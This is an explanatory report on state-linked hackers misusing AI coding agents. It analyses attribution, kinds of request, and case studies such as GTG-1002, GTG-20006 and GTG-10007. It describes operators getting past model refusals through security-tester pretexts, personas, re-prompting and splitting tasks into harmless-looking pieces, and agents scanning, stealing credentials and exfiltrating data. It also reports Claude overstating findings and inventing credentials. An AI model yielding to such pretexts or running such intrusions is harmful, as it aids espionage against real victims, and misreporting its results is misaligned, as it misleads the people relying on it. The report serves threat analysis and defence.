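# State-linked misuse of AI coding tools, and safeguards that do not depend on catching a jailbreak

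## What are AI coding tools, who are state-linked users, and when is no jailbreak involved?

AI coding tools write and change software using a large language model, a system trained to predict and produce text. Early ones suggested the next few lines of code in an editor or answered questions in a chat window. The leading products are now coding agents, in which a program lets an AI model read files, write code and run commands. Claude Code, from the US company Anthropic, and Codex, from its rival OpenAI, are two of the best known. Programmers use them to fix bugs, build websites and run tests. Government hackers, police units and weapons researchers also use them, and much of what they ask for is the same sort of work.

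A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Public discussion of AI misuse tends to focus on jailbreaks, but a user does not need one to get a login page or a script that tidies a spreadsheet. Whether such help does harm depends on who the user is and what the finished software will do, and the request may not reveal either. The provider (the company that runs the model and can see, limit or end its use) therefore has to look for other evidence.

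### How a coding agent works

A coding agent consists of a model, which normally runs on the provider's servers, and a program called the harness, which runs on the user's computer or a rented one. The harness does what a language model cannot do alone, such as open a file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how the two work together in Codex. The user types an instruction, and the harness combines it with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note on the working folder, then sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and a single instruction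 can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives an example in which a user types four words, "fix the failing tests", and the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. Claude Code can run any command that the user could type, so it is not limited to programming.

The loop also determines what a provider can see. Each Codex request carries the conversation so far, including the output of earlier commands, so OpenAI's servers process file contents, error messages and the names of the machines involved as well as the user's own words. OpenAI's view is limited, however, because some customers have agreements under which it does not retain their data. As Bolin noted, users can also point the Codex harness at any server that accepts the same request format. That server could be running an open-weight model,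 which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight.

Several features let a coding agent do longer and more repetitive work. A skill is a saved set of instructions that the agent loads to repeat a kind of task. Saved project memory carries information from one session to the next. A session is one continuous working exchange between a user and a model, and it starts without the history of earlier sessions. Claude Code therefore starts each session by loading a file of standing instructions that the user writes and a set of notes that the model writes. Anthropic's glossary also describes the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting an agent to outside tools such as databases and web browsers, and subagents, which work on delegated tasks in parallel and return a summary to the main conversation.

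Office software teams use all of this every day. Some of the groups in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) used it too. Anthropic gives a GTG number to each group it finds misusing its models. The human operator behind GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, stepped in mainly to edit the skills that drove its workflows. GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, saved target lists and standing instructions in memory and had a lead agent assign reconnaissance to many subagents.

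In one common mode, Claude Code uses a classifier to review most actions before the agent takes them. A classifier is an automated filter that scores requests or outputs and can flag or block them. This one mainly protects users from their own agent, for example when a web page contains hostile instructions, and it is a poor way to judge whether the user means well.

### Who counts as state-linked

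A state-linked actor is a government body, its contractor, or a group that investigators assess to work for or in line with a government. The category needs to be wide because governments contract out so much of this work. Microsoft, whose names for hacking groups are widely used, defines nation-state actors as those acting on behalf of a state-aligned programme or at its direction, whatever the motive. Its names for Chinese groups end in "Typhoon" and those for Russian groups end in "Blizzard". It lists the Chinese contractor i-Soon as Houndstooth Typhoon. Microsoft has a separate category for companies that sell cyberweapons to customers who then choose the targets. It gives a new group a temporary "Storm" number until it is highly confident about who is behind the group.

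Anthropic's 2026 cases cover most of this range. One user was a municipal cyber police unit in China. Another was probably an independent consultant in Bamako working with Mali's intelligence service. GTG-27005, a team in Russia that set out to build an armed drone swarm, is at the edge of the category. Its members claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and other state bodies. Anthropic could not verify the claim and judged them to be freelancers rather than a state entity.

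Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an operation. *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, by the scholars Rid and Buchanan, describes it as reducing uncertainty on three levels. As the security specialist Zeltser summarises them in *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, the tactical level concerns the technical facts of an incident, the operational level concerns the campaign and the people running it, and the strategic level concerns who bears responsibility and why it matters politically. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, investigators start with the attackers' methods and malicious software, move on to the servers they used, and combine this with what is known of their motives.

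A provider can see account details and prompts that outside investigators lack. Sometimes this evidence is direct, as when one user in a Chinese religious-affairs case told Claude that they were an information security officer for the state. More often it is circumstantial. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of Korean-language accounts whose working hours and interests matched outside reporting on a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions. These details fitted the usual pattern for North Korean hackers, but OpenAI declined to make its own attribution.

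Some actors make a provider's task harder by working through stolen API keys (an API key is a secret code that lets software use a model and bills the key's owner), so their activity appears under an innocent customer's name. Providers also have one less clue to work with. Anthropic concluded that technical sophistication is no longer the reliable sign of state backing that analysts used to consider it, since lone operators with AI agents now run campaigns that once took a skilled team.

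Analysts usually attach a confidence level to an attribution. Sophos, a security company, reserves high confidence for judgements based on consistent, good-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps or assumptions and little sign of deception. Even then, the judgement may be wrong. Moderate or medium confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough or sufficiently corroborated for the higher rating. Low confidence, by the usual convention, means that the information is fragmentary or doubtful.

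Confidence is how far analysts trust the basis for a judgement, and it is often confused with probability, which is how likely the judgement is to be true. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff, found that most US agencies agreed on three levels of confidence but not on the criteria for them. Analysts also seemed to default to "moderate" for most products. "Medium" confidence may therefore not mean the same thing in reports from different organisations.

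Each confidence level applies to a specific claim, not to the whole case. In the case of GTG-14022, which produced briefings on Chinese dissidents, Anthropic had medium confidence that the user was a contractor for government clients, and high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor. Only the first rating concerns the link to a state.

### Four kinds of request

Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a web dashboard that reads a table of positions, draws them on a map and sends an alert when a marker enters a chosen area. A delivery firm would want this to track its vans, and a security service might want it to track people it is watching. The code could be identical in both cases, with only the table connected to it afterwards being different. This is an ordinary-looking request, meaning one whose text would be acceptable from a legitimate programmer, whatever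 the purpose behind it.

The user could present the same project to the model in other ways. They might ask outright for a tool to track named dissidents, which is an openly harmful request. They might add text to that request crafted to defeat the model's training, which is a jailbreak. Or they might offer a pretext, a false account of who they are or why they need the work, such as claiming to run a delivery firm. In hacking cases, a natural pretext is that the target has hired the user as a security tester.

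The four kinds of request differ in where the evidence of misuse lies. In an openly harmful request, it is in the plain meaning of the words, and in a jailbreak, it is often in the odd way the request is written. A pretext is false because of facts about the user, which a model cannot easily check from inside a conversation. An ordinary-looking request may involve no lie, since the user never gave a reason and nobody expects programmers to give one.

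Disclosures from both companies suggest that the distinction affects results. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, and that the hacking groups it banned had mostly made innocuous ones. It put these in a "gray zone" along with translating texts, modifying code and creating websites. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from GTG-30006, an Iranian actor building tools to spy on people in Iran. Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent once the actor had split the project into harmless-looking web development tasks. The company gave no refusal rate for those tasks, so the size of the gap is unknown.

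GTG-30006 relied on split work, which means dividing a project over requests, sessions or accounts so that no single part shows its purpose. Even an openly harmful project can then become a series of ordinary-looking requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that some actors use different AI models at different points in an operation, so the parts need not all go to one company. Split work is hard to spot without putting the pieces together, because honest engineers also build large programs in small pieces.

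Some requests also look more ordinary than others. In 2025, OpenAI banned a Russian-speaking malware developer, apparently a criminal and not a state employee, who had asked for low-level components that the company described as not inherently malicious. Some of them, such as code for reading a browser's saved passwords, are things few programmers ever need. Such a request is acceptable from some people, but it would make a reviewer look more closely.

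Real cases mix these kinds. In the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code, the operators divided attacks into separate tasks, wrote crafted prompts and adopted personas, according to MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. That entry classes all three as ways of bypassing the model's guardrails, and many reports would call them all "jailbreaking". Using one word for all three hides a practical difference, because a filter that recognises crafted prompts does nothing about a false job title or an ordinary request for a script.

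In some cases, it is unclear whether the user jailbroke the model. A Chinese security user asked Claude to read and produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, and Claude refused. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Anthropic recorded that the user got past the refusal by re-prompting, which could mean a jailbreak, a new pretext or blander wording.

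### Stages of an intrusion

Many of the disclosed cases are intrusions, in which someone enters a computer network without permission. Intrusions tend to follow a sequence that security specialists call a kill chain, though real attackers skip stages or go back to earlier ones. The attackers first study the target and look for weak points (reconnaissance). They then get in, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in exposed software (initial access). Once inside, they arrange a way to return (persistence), gather more passwords (credential theft) and move from one machine to the next (lateral movement). Finally, they find and gather the data they came for (collection) and copy it out (exfiltration).

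ATT&CK, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, is the standard catalogue of what attackers do at each stage of an attack. Each technique has a name and a number, so that different companies can be sure they are describing the same behaviour. Scanning a target's systems from outside is T1595, with a sub-entry for scans that look for known weaknesses. MITRE has used ATT&CK to classify the 2025 Claude Code campaign. Obtaining an AI tool counts as a separate technique, listed among the ways of acquiring capabilities. Most of the other techniques, such as scanning, logging in with stolen passwords and copying databases, would have been familiar to a defender ten years ago. Anthropic similarly said that the attacks in its 2026 cases were of well-known types, but that the cost of the labour had changed.

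ATT&CK covers what attackers do to obtain tools and enter systems. It is much less useful when a police force builds a monitoring platform over records it already holds, or when an engineer writes guidance software for a rocket, because those projects may involve no intrusion.

### From assistants to agents

OpenAI began its public threat reporting on 14 February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), which came from joint work with Microsoft. It had closed the accounts of five groups: Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon (both linked to China), Crimson Sandstorm (Iran), Emerald Sleet (North Korea) and Forest Blizzard (Russia). They had used its models to look up public information, translate technical papers, find errors in code, write basic scripts and draft text probably meant for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or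 plant malware. OpenAI judged that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, gave them only limited, incremental help beyond what other tools already offered. By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks, state-linked or not, and its hacking cases still showed no new offensive capability. In September 2025, however, a group probably linked to China had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, with agents carrying out most of the work. A year later Anthropic reported that AI had directly executed or orchestrated a majority of the operations it described, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. Part of this contrast comes from the sources, because the early disclosures are OpenAI's and the later ones mostly Anthropic's, and Anthropic chose its 2026 cases for being notable, not typical. Even so, by 2026 several groups were using models to run commands inside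 victims' networks, which none of the activity OpenAI listed in 2024 had involved.

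## What happened in the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, and over the next ten days its investigators mapped an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The targets, which Anthropic did not name, included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), was published on 13 November and labelled the group behind the campaign GTG-1002.

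Investigators confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, and Anthropic gave no exact count. Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying the group had breached thirty or more organisations, but that was the number it targeted. The successful intrusions still mattered because the victims included technology corporations and government agencies of clear interest to a spy service. Anthropic believed this was the first documented case of a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human intervention.

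### Who was behind it

In its full report, Anthropic called GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group without stating a confidence level. Its shorter article of the same title (2025) made the attribution with "high confidence". Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. He said the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He also said there was more evidence that he could not share.

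Activity that follows office hours and holidays is weak evidence of state backing, since a private company in the same country could keep the same schedule. The overlap in infrastructure is much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the details outsiders would need to check it. China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

Later descriptions differ in how firmly they tie the group to a state. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, told Congress in December 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored the group. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". MITRE ATT&CK uses "likely China nexus", where "likely" leaves room for doubt and "nexus" can cover a looser tie than sponsorship.

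### The campaign, phase by phase

Before attacking anyone, the operators built a framework around Claude Code. It split an attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to Claude subagents, tracked progress and combined the results over many sessions. It also gave Claude access to standard open-source security tools through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic found little custom malware, and the group's own engineering had gone into connecting existing parts.

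Anthropic's account divides the campaign into six phases. People did most of the work in the first, choosing the targets and entering them into the framework. They also had to get Claude to take part, since Anthropic had trained it to avoid this sort of harm.

The second phase was reconnaissance. Agents studied several targets at once, kept a separate record for each and listed the hundreds of services and connection points they found. In one of the successful intrusions, they mapped the victim's internal network and picked out the databases worth reaching. People did little of the searching, but Klein told CyberScoop that a human reviewed Claude's list of findings before any testing began.

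In the third phase, agents looked for a weakness, researched it, wrote code to exploit it and tested the code. They then wrote a report for a human operator, who decided whether to go ahead. In Anthropic's example, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

The fourth phase took place inside the victim's network. Agents gathered passwords and other credentials, tried them on one system after another and worked out how much access each one gave. People reviewed what the agents had gathered and authorised entry to the most sensitive systems.

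The agents had the most freedom in the fifth phase, collection. At one technology company, they searched databases, extracted records, sorted them by intelligence value and created an account to get back in later. A person then approved the final set of data to take. In Anthropic's example of this phase, the agents worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes.

Documentation is listed as the sixth phase, but it went on throughout the campaign. Agents kept structured notes on what they had found, stolen and tried, so that another operator could take over or the campaign could resume after a break. Anthropic saw signs that the group had given other teams its continuing access to victims' systems for longer-term spying. Banning the Claude accounts would not have removed that access.

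### What the "80 to 90 percent" counts

Most coverage repeated Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but the company has worded this estimate in three ways. In the full report, Claude carried out about 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" independently, and humans supplied 10 to 20 percent of total effort. In the shorter article, AI performed 80 to 90 percent "of the campaign". Graham testified that the group had automated about 80 to 90 percent of the work that previously required humans (House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

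These percentages measure different things. Tactical work is the hands-on part of an attack, such as scanning, testing passwords and sorting files. A campaign also includes planning and preparation. Work that "previously required humans" excludes anything hackers had already automated with ordinary scripts.

The evidence fits the first wording best. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of operations, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, all of which it could observe on its own service. It did not say whether it had counted tasks, requests or hours, and its worked examples do not make this clear. If the human and AI work ran one after the other, people accounted for between 1 and 14 percent of the time in each example, depending on which ends of the time ranges one uses. That is roughly in line with the headline figure, but the examples cover only two stages of an attack.

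A larger limitation is that Anthropic could directly see only the use of Claude, not the hours people spent choosing targets, arranging servers or building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that the framework was the hardest part of the system and took intensive human work. Connecting the outside tools also needed skilled programmers. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how much labour the group needed to get started.

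The figure also isn't a success rate, because time an agent spends on a failed attack still counts as work. It doesn't show how much AI improved on older automation, since a conventional scanner can also run for hours unattended. Klein's estimate that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI is a closer measure of the benefit, but he gave no calculation, and Anthropic did not disclose how many operators there were.

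Anthropic also had to correct a claim about speed in the shorter article, which originally described "thousands of requests per second". The next day Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The full report treats the corrected rate as proof that the model was working autonomously. A person could not have typed every request that quickly, but a simple script could have sent them, so the rate cannot show how much judgement the model exercised between requests.

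### The model's errors

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. According to Anthropic, the operators had to check all of Claude's results carefully, which made the campaign less effective and remains an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

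Anthropic did not publish an error rate or estimate the hours lost, so it is hard to judge how much Claude's mistakes set the operators back. Some mistakes, such as false passwords, would have been easy to catch because the agents were already testing credentials. Deciding whether a document is really secret takes more knowledge of the target, so people probably did that. Yet the human reviews in Anthropic's examples lasted twenty minutes at most, so either the operators could check the results quickly or they put up with a fair number of errors.

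Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the claimed level of autonomy because of the errors. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mitrokotsa described the operation as "a hybrid model" in which humans supervised the critical decisions, and argued that existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. The first point is compatible with most of Anthropic's account, because agents can perform most of the steps and still need a supervisor to discard some of the results. The second is harder to assess without knowing what the group could have done with the same tools and no language model.

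### Was it a jailbreak?

The operators got Claude's help by using a pretext and splitting up the work. Anthropic called this "jailbreaking" in its shorter article but described it in the full report as role-play and "social engineering", the usual term for tricking a person into giving access. Graham told Congress that the group had deceived the model into believing it was doing ethical security tests.

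There is a reasonable case for calling this a jailbreak. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to attack people's networks, and the operators wrote careful prompts that led it to attack them anyway. That meets any definition of a jailbreak based on its result.

Companies pay specialists to test the security of their own systems, and Claude's training does not rule out all such work. Many of the operators' requests would have been legitimate if their account had been true, and Claude had no easy way to check whether it was.

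GTG-1002 is best treated as a borderline case because, unlike an ordinary-looking request, a request to probe another organisation's network at least raises the question of whether the user has permission.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, which supports this reading. The company then improved its classifiers for hacking, began building early-warning systems for autonomous attacks, and worked on ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts. Of these measures, only the classifiers mainly concern the content of individual requests.

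### The dispute over the report

Security researchers objected first to the lack of evidence they could use. A threat report normally includes indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can search for in their own networks, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained no actionable intelligence and that existing defences could detect the off-the-shelf techniques in it. A specialist who writes as djnn complained that Anthropic had not named the tools, described the stolen information or explained how a security team might recognise an AI agent in its network, as The Stack reported. By contrast, the security company Volexity had published indicators a month earlier in its report on a hacking group that it believed was using language models.

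Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations with which it had agreements. That would have helped those organisations, but it gave everyone else nothing to check. Anthropic has since changed its practice somewhat, and its September 2026 report includes indicators for several other groups. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) counts 30 ATT&CK techniques for GTG-1002, which had the maximum risk score in its study of 832 banned accounts.

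A second objection concerned how autonomous the campaign was. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often humans had intervened or how reliable the results were. Klein called the campaign the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but agreed that it still needed a human operator. The diagram in Anthropic's report shows at least four points at which a person checks Claude's output or sends Claude back to work, and the company estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

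Much of this argument is about the difference between executing and directing an attack. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial and that what was new was how far AI had coordinated them. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many details of the story were plausible but that it was probably overstated. Both views are consistent with an operation in which people made a few important decisions and AI agents did most of the work in between.

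Politicians also described the campaign inconsistently. The heading of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) describes an "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" operation. At the hearing three weeks later, Representative Josh Brecheen spoke of complex attacks with "little to no human interaction". The heading is closer to what Anthropic documented.

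Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack. Meta released open-weight models, so it also had an interest in that argument. Anthropic had reasons to present the case as a milestone, since it sells AI for cyber defence and recommended such tools in the same report. But it also had to admit that spies had used its product to break into government agencies and that its safeguards had not stopped them at the start. Anthropic's conflict of interest is a reason to want outside evidence, particularly for the percentages, but it does not show that the company invented the campaign.

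The Chinese state hackers may have used an American service simply because Claude Code was good at the job and they expected to go undetected for a while, which they did. Graham testified that the operators had invested heavily in network infrastructure to avoid detection, which suggests they did not want to be caught. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group could have built its own tool with less risk of detection. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be noticed in order to send Washington a message, but this is speculation.

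MITRE ATT&CK, which classifies reported behaviour, later added the campaign to its catalogue. The entry follows Anthropic's account closely, even listing the stages of the attack in the same order, and does not identify a victim or add an independent investigation. Its statement that the group performed operations up to and including data theft "at approximately 30 entities" is less careful than Anthropic's account, because a reader could easily conclude that all thirty lost data. The entry is useful for comparing GTG-1002 with other hackers, but it should not count as a second source.

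### GTG-1002 and GTG-10002

Anthropic's September 2026 report mentions a "GTG-10002, as previously reported" among groups that had developed their own autonomous attack frameworks. This is almost certainly GTG-1002 under a longer number. The description fits the November 2025 case, the old label does not appear in the report, and every label there has five digits where the old one had four. Guru and colleagues were still writing GTG-1002 in June 2026, so the change probably came that summer. Anthropic has not explicitly stated the match. Counting the two labels separately would almost certainly count one Chinese group twice, though Anthropic reported that other groups had by then adopted the same methods.

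## How have state-linked hackers used coding tools since then?

The intrusion cases disclosed in 2026 range from spies who let agents run most of an operation to hackers who asked a chatbot to fix their scripts. The fullest accounts come from Anthropic, whose September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers in those cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Google and OpenAI have published shorter accounts of more groups.

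### GTG-20006: a Russian espionage group

GTG-20006 spied mainly on Ukraine and on companies that supply military drones. Anthropic identified one operator as a Russian speaker whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage. It said its attribution was consistent with public reporting that links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, but it gave no confidence level. Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group also known as APT29 and Cozy Bear, to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR).

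Some of the support for this attribution comes from Microsoft. In July 2026, it described hackers who broke into hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach particular guests, and Anthropic saw GTG-20006 using the same method. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that Microsoft had linked the hotel operation to Storm-2945, a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard. The Storm number suggests that some doubt remained about exactly who was responsible. Anthropic also knew of Microsoft's conclusion when it published its own, so the two judgements are not independent. This is still the best-supported state link among Anthropic's 2026 hacking cases, because the two companies could see different parts of the operation.

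Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that the group had included in its plans, studied or attacked. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and they included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* said the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes organisations that the group had only studied or included in its plans. The count is also loose, since Anthropic said the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

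The group used Claude at every stage. Agents gathered public information about possible targets, set up servers and web addresses for phishing, sent the emails and checked which recipients had fallen for them. They also carried out parts of the intrusions directly, running commands on victims' systems, gathering passwords and moving from one machine to another. Afterwards they sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Agents also checked whether security products were detecting the group's malware, and reworked it if so.

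Much of this activity relied on skills, so a good deal of the human work was maintaining them. A request to repair a saved workflow can look much the same whether the workflow sends phishing emails or customer newsletters.

Anthropic also said that a person made each individual targeting decision in this case. This fits the account of the skills if the operators picked the victims and left most of the steps to agents. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. Anthropic gave this as an example of autonomy but did not say how much the model decided.

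The known results of GTG-20006's hacking are much more specific than those Anthropic gave for GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 campaign. GTG-20006 exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out the product's design, parts and suppliers, along with details of a product the company had not announced. The group phished cloud email accounts and obtained mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, along with registry data on more than half a million companies.

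The group hacked some victims to reach other people. It compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then combined the hotels' guest records with data from guests' devices to find people connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone makers. It also took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian, with at least two former senior Ukrainian officials among its targets.

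Anthropic did not explain how the group got Claude to take part, and its account of the case mentions no jailbreak. Claude would need no persuasion to set up a server or sort documents. Gathering passwords on someone else's network is harder to pass off as normal programming, so the operators may have used a pretext for that step, as GTG-1002 did.

### GTG-10007: agent teams in Changsha

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries and businesses in retail, energy, healthcare and finance.

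Its operators ran several projects at once. In one, agents studied the networks of foreign governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. In others, they examined security products for flaws, developed malware or collected documents. Teams of subagents did much of the work, and the projects shared tools and servers.

The group put much of its effort into finding zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker does not know about. Agents looked for possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies of the product in the group's lab. Anthropic reported that this research found several unknown flaws in a major security product, and that the operators confirmed them in the lab. A separate workflow for network devices produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in one month, but Anthropic did not say how many were real.

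Another thirteen agents ran on a schedule, downloading public web pages, including pages from US military and government sites, and looking at social media profiles. A connected program summarised and scored what they found in the style of an intelligence report, then sent digests to a portal for distribution. All of this continued when the operators were away.

The operators spent their time developing the systems, reading the output and carrying out intrusions when the automated work found an opening or they had a working password. During these intrusions, an agent still did much of the work inside the network. The operators took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education technology company, and they reached a retailer's live systems and showed they could change them. They obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

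### Was GTG-10007 working for the Chinese state?

Anthropic called GTG-10007 an espionage operation, but it did not call the group state-sponsored or say how confident it was in any link with the Chinese government. Readers have to infer any link from what Anthropic published about the operators and their work.

The best evidence of a state link is that the group collected military doctrine, regional defence reporting and policy papers, which are of little use to an ordinary criminal. Anthropic judged that the selection matched state intelligence priorities. The portal also suggests that the group had, or expected, readers. But the material was public, and students could have gathered it to demonstrate a system they hoped to sell, without any agency asking for it.

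The operators' ties to the security industry are weaker evidence. One of the students had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Security companies everywhere recruit people with these skills, so these ties don't establish who, if anyone, was paying for the operation.

The choice of victims is the main reason for doubt. The group's automated work covered targets around the world, but Anthropic found that the operators worked hands-on only against victims in China. A foreign intelligence service would have little use for a Chinese retailer's systems. The Southeast Asian records are hard to reconcile with this finding unless the automated workflows obtained them without a person taking over.

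The domestic victims make it harder to treat the operation as straightforward foreign espionage, but they don't rule out a government client, because Chinese hacking contractors also work for police forces at home. The published facts fit a small contractor, but also a few skilled students building a portfolio and hoping to find a buyer. A state link is possible, but this evidence supports only low confidence in one. CyberScoop's description of the case as two undergraduates running an "exploit foundry" leaves out the other operators, whose backgrounds Anthropic did not describe.

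### Two Iran-linked cases

Anthropic described the users in GTG-30004 and GTG-30005 as "Iran-nexus", without stating a confidence level. GTG-30004 used Claude to build and run a system that added details from public sources to an existing list of targets, profiling hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. In separate sessions in Persian, the same actor adapted an open-source tool for stealing passwords and worked on disguising malware. Anthropic reported no successful intrusion, so the case is evidence only of preparation.

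GTG-30005 collected public information about US naval forces in the region and had Claude help turn it into handbooks with targeting recommendations. The material included names of US personnel from photo captions, along with published signals from ships and aircraft. GTG-30005 also had Claude catalogue known flaws in shipboard communications equipment. This could be a first step towards an attack, though Anthropic did not report one.

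The same account was developing software for Iranian state systems, including parts of a surveillance platform. This is stronger evidence of a government link than the naval research, which a private enthusiast could have done. GTG-30006, the Iranian actor that split its spying tools into harmless-looking web tasks, also used Claude for building and testing, not for live operations.

### What Google has seen on Gemini

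Google can sometimes connect what hackers ask its AI model, Gemini, with what they do afterwards, because the company also tracks hacking groups and investigates break-ins. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* said that Google had come to understand these connections better. For example, a group based in China used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on people in Pakistan, and soon afterwards included similar targets in a campaign.

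The February report covers the last quarter of 2025, when government-backed hackers used Gemini for coding and scripting, studying targets and known flaws, and work after a break-in. Google gives established groups an APT number (for "advanced persistent threat") and uses UNC ("uncategorised") for activity it has not yet classified. It called APT42 an Iranian government-backed actor. It described the Chinese groups APT31, APT41 and UNC795 as "PRC-based", a term that gives their location but does not by itself establish who employs them.

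Much of the coding help was mundane. Hackers Google considered likely to be APT41 pasted in the instruction pages of open-source tools and asked for explanations and examples. APT42 used Gemini to write and debug code for new malware. UNC795 consulted Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research, and built a tool that used AI to audit software for flaws. When UNC795 asked for capabilities that broke Google's rules, Gemini did not comply. Requests for help with an auditing tool are much harder to refuse, because software companies also audit code for flaws.

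APT31 posed as a security researcher testing a set of hacking tools, then directed Gemini to analyse security flaws and plan tests against specific US organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the assets tied to all these groups, and concluded that it had not yet seen state hackers gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI.

Three months later, the May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a move towards "industrial-scale" use. APT45, a North Korean group, had sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws one after another and check code that exploits them. Google judged that building such a collection of exploits would be impractical without AI. It did not say how many of them the group used against real victims.

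The May report also describes a request that looked ordinary. APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up work on an application for managing a fleet of devices, the kind of software that phone companies and delivery firms need. Google inferred from technical details in the code that APT27 probably wanted the application to run a network of relays that would hide where its attacks came from.

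In the most agent-like case in the May report, a suspected China-linked actor used two publicly available agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. One framework recorded its findings about the target and chose which tool to try next, while the other looked for flaws and checked whether they were real. The case may not have involved Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought this approach could work with minimal human oversight, but it did not report whether the actor broke in.

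### OpenAI's cases

In most of the state-linked hacking cases OpenAI has reported, people asked ChatGPT for help with their work. In June 2025, the company said it had banned accounts associated with two Chinese groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. Their users had asked for help with tasks such as changing scripts, fixing system settings and setting up servers. In October 2025, OpenAI described Chinese-language accounts that sought help with phishing messages and hacking tools, in addition to the Korean-language accounts whose activity resembled that of North Korean hackers.

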